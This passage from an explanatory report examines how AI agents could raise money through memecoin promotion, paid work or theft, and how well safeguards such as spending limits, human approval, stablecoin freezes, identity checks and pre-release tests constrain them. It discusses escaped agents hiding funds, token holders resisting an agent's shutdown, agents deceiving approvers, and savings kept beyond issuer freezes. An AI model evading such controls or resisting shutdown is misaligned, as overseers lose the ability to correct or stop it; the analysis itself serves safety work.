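The agent that made the $200 published more than 2,000 blog posts, so it earned about ten cents a post. Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. A leading agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since, so paid work probably brings in more now. It is also legal and attracts little attention, so it would be the obvious choice for a system that could do it well.

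Theft is more attractive to a system with strong hacking skills. Allen and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help. A system that could exploit such flaws in a crypto service would not need to spend months building a following.

The attention route is therefore most useful to agents that can write entertaining posts and operate a wallet but aren't good enough to hack or hold down skilled work. The strongest models of late 2026 may already be more capable than that. Cheaper models that people run themselves, without monitoring, are more likely to fit this description.

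### Public money and hidden systems

It is still reasonable to take this route seriously. Launching a token costs almost nothing, so an agent can fail hundreds of times and still profit. It doesn't need a bank account or an employer, and it doesn't need to lie, because memecoin buyers already know the coin has no earnings behind it. Asking openly for resources hasn't put people off either, as Truth Terminal's $50,000 grant showed.

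Token promotion is a bad way to make money secretly, though, because it works only if many people are watching, and some of them will watch the wallet too. Sniper bots tracked the wallets of Spore.fun's agents, and journalists and analysts reported on Truth Terminal's holdings within days. Marino and Juels worry about a rogue system that raises funds through routine trades that nobody notices among millions of others. Raising money that way takes more trading skill than promotion does, and most agents in public tests were not good at trading.

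An AI system that has escaped from a laboratory would want to avoid publicity, and the people looking for it could trace its money from the ledger to the company that rented it a server. An agent with a willing owner can operate openly, because people may know that it is an AI and that it is getting richer but see no reason to stop it. The more realistic threat model for these markets starts with an agent whose owner gradually gives it more money and less supervision.

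An agent's owner may also have a financial reason to keep it running. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus, much like a tax, into a wallet it shares with the developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent agents do. A developer who collects this income would lose it by shutting the copies down.

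### Holders as defenders

If an AI agent has a token named after it, the token's price will probably fall when a social network suspends the agent or its developer switches it off. That gives everyone who holds the token, possibly thousands of strangers, a reason to object. The agent doesn't have to pay them or persuade them of anything beyond the token's prospects, so it would keep some of this influence even if it had no money.

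In no public case have holders prevented a shutdown, but there are signs that they could have a motive to. GOAT's owners had a reason to spread the false rumour about its origin. Some GameStop shareholders came to see holding the stock as a cause, which suggests that a financial stake can turn into loyalty that lasts beyond the first losses.

Most holders would have little money at stake. The median wallet that had held GOAT was down by one cent. A few large holders could have millions at stake, along with the followers or lawyers to make trouble for a company that suspended the agent. But these holders care about the price, so they can turn against the agent just as quickly. For example, some GOAT holders sold because of a single misspelling.

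This creates a problem for plans to let a community pause an agent by vote. Blockchain projects usually give people votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Allen and colleagues report that this concentrates power among the wealthy, that votes are easy to buy, and that low turnout lets a minority decide. If the voters also owned the agent's token, pausing the agent would cut the value of their investment. A pause vote would be more reliable if the voters had no stake in the token's price.

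### Safeguards people already use

Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that most agents that trade on blockchains have preset limits on what they can spend and which actions they can take, but this doesn't show how well the limits work. A limit on each transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending away its whole holding by mistake. It wouldn't stop an agent from accumulating money, and a profiting operator can raise the limit. Allen and colleagues also suggest automatic circuit breakers, which would suspend an agent whose spending suddenly speeds up.

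Human approval was the main safeguard on Truth Terminal, whose wallet Ayrey controlled. This safeguard depends on the approver's judgment, and Ayrey's could have been biased because he owned some of the same tokens as the bot. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that require a second signature, from a person or a more trusted agent, and warn that an agent might learn to deceive people into approving its requests.

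Freezes are among the few controls that work after the money has moved. Allen and colleagues confirm that Circle and Tether, the two best-known issuers of dollar-pegged tokens (stablecoins), freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. The same power allowed the temporary freeze in the LIBRA case. Issuers could freeze the funds of many agents, since agents mostly deal in stablecoins, particularly USDC, according to Wu. Bitcoin can't be frozen this way because it has no issuer. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in which 36 language models faced 9,000 financial scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time, but Bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The institute promotes Bitcoin, so the experiment should be repeated independently. If the result holds, agents would tend to keep their savings in Bitcoin, beyond the reach of issuer freezes.

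Identity checks hampered the models in Black and colleagues' tests when they tried to copy themselves onto outside machines. An exchange's identity checks could also keep an agent from cashing out. These checks are weaker against an agent with a human partner, who can open the account in their own name, and they don't affect an agent that pays for everything in crypto. Marino and Juels add that some exchanges enforce the checks badly.

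Labelling bots may help less than people hope. On the Ethereum blockchain, a standard called ERC-8004 lets agents register public descriptions of themselves, but Allen and colleagues point out that registering a description doesn't make it true. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, warning labels had at most a modest effect on fraud. A label could even help an agent sell tokens, since many of GOAT's buyers apparently wanted the author to be an AI.

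Tests before release cover some of the steps an agent would take. According to Marino and Juels, developers who test for self-replication have checked whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Marino and Juels want further tests of whether agents create fraudulent contracts or hide their transactions, and whether an agent without access to crypto can gain access on its own. They would run this last test on every agent, including those that nobody intends to give a wallet.

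None of the tests they describe measures whether a model can attract buyers and sell to them. A realistic test would cost real people money, and simulated buyers are a poor substitute. It would be easier to test whether a model tries to do this. A developer could give it a token, a social media account on a closed network and an instruction to make a profit, then check whether it lies about the token or hides that it is selling.
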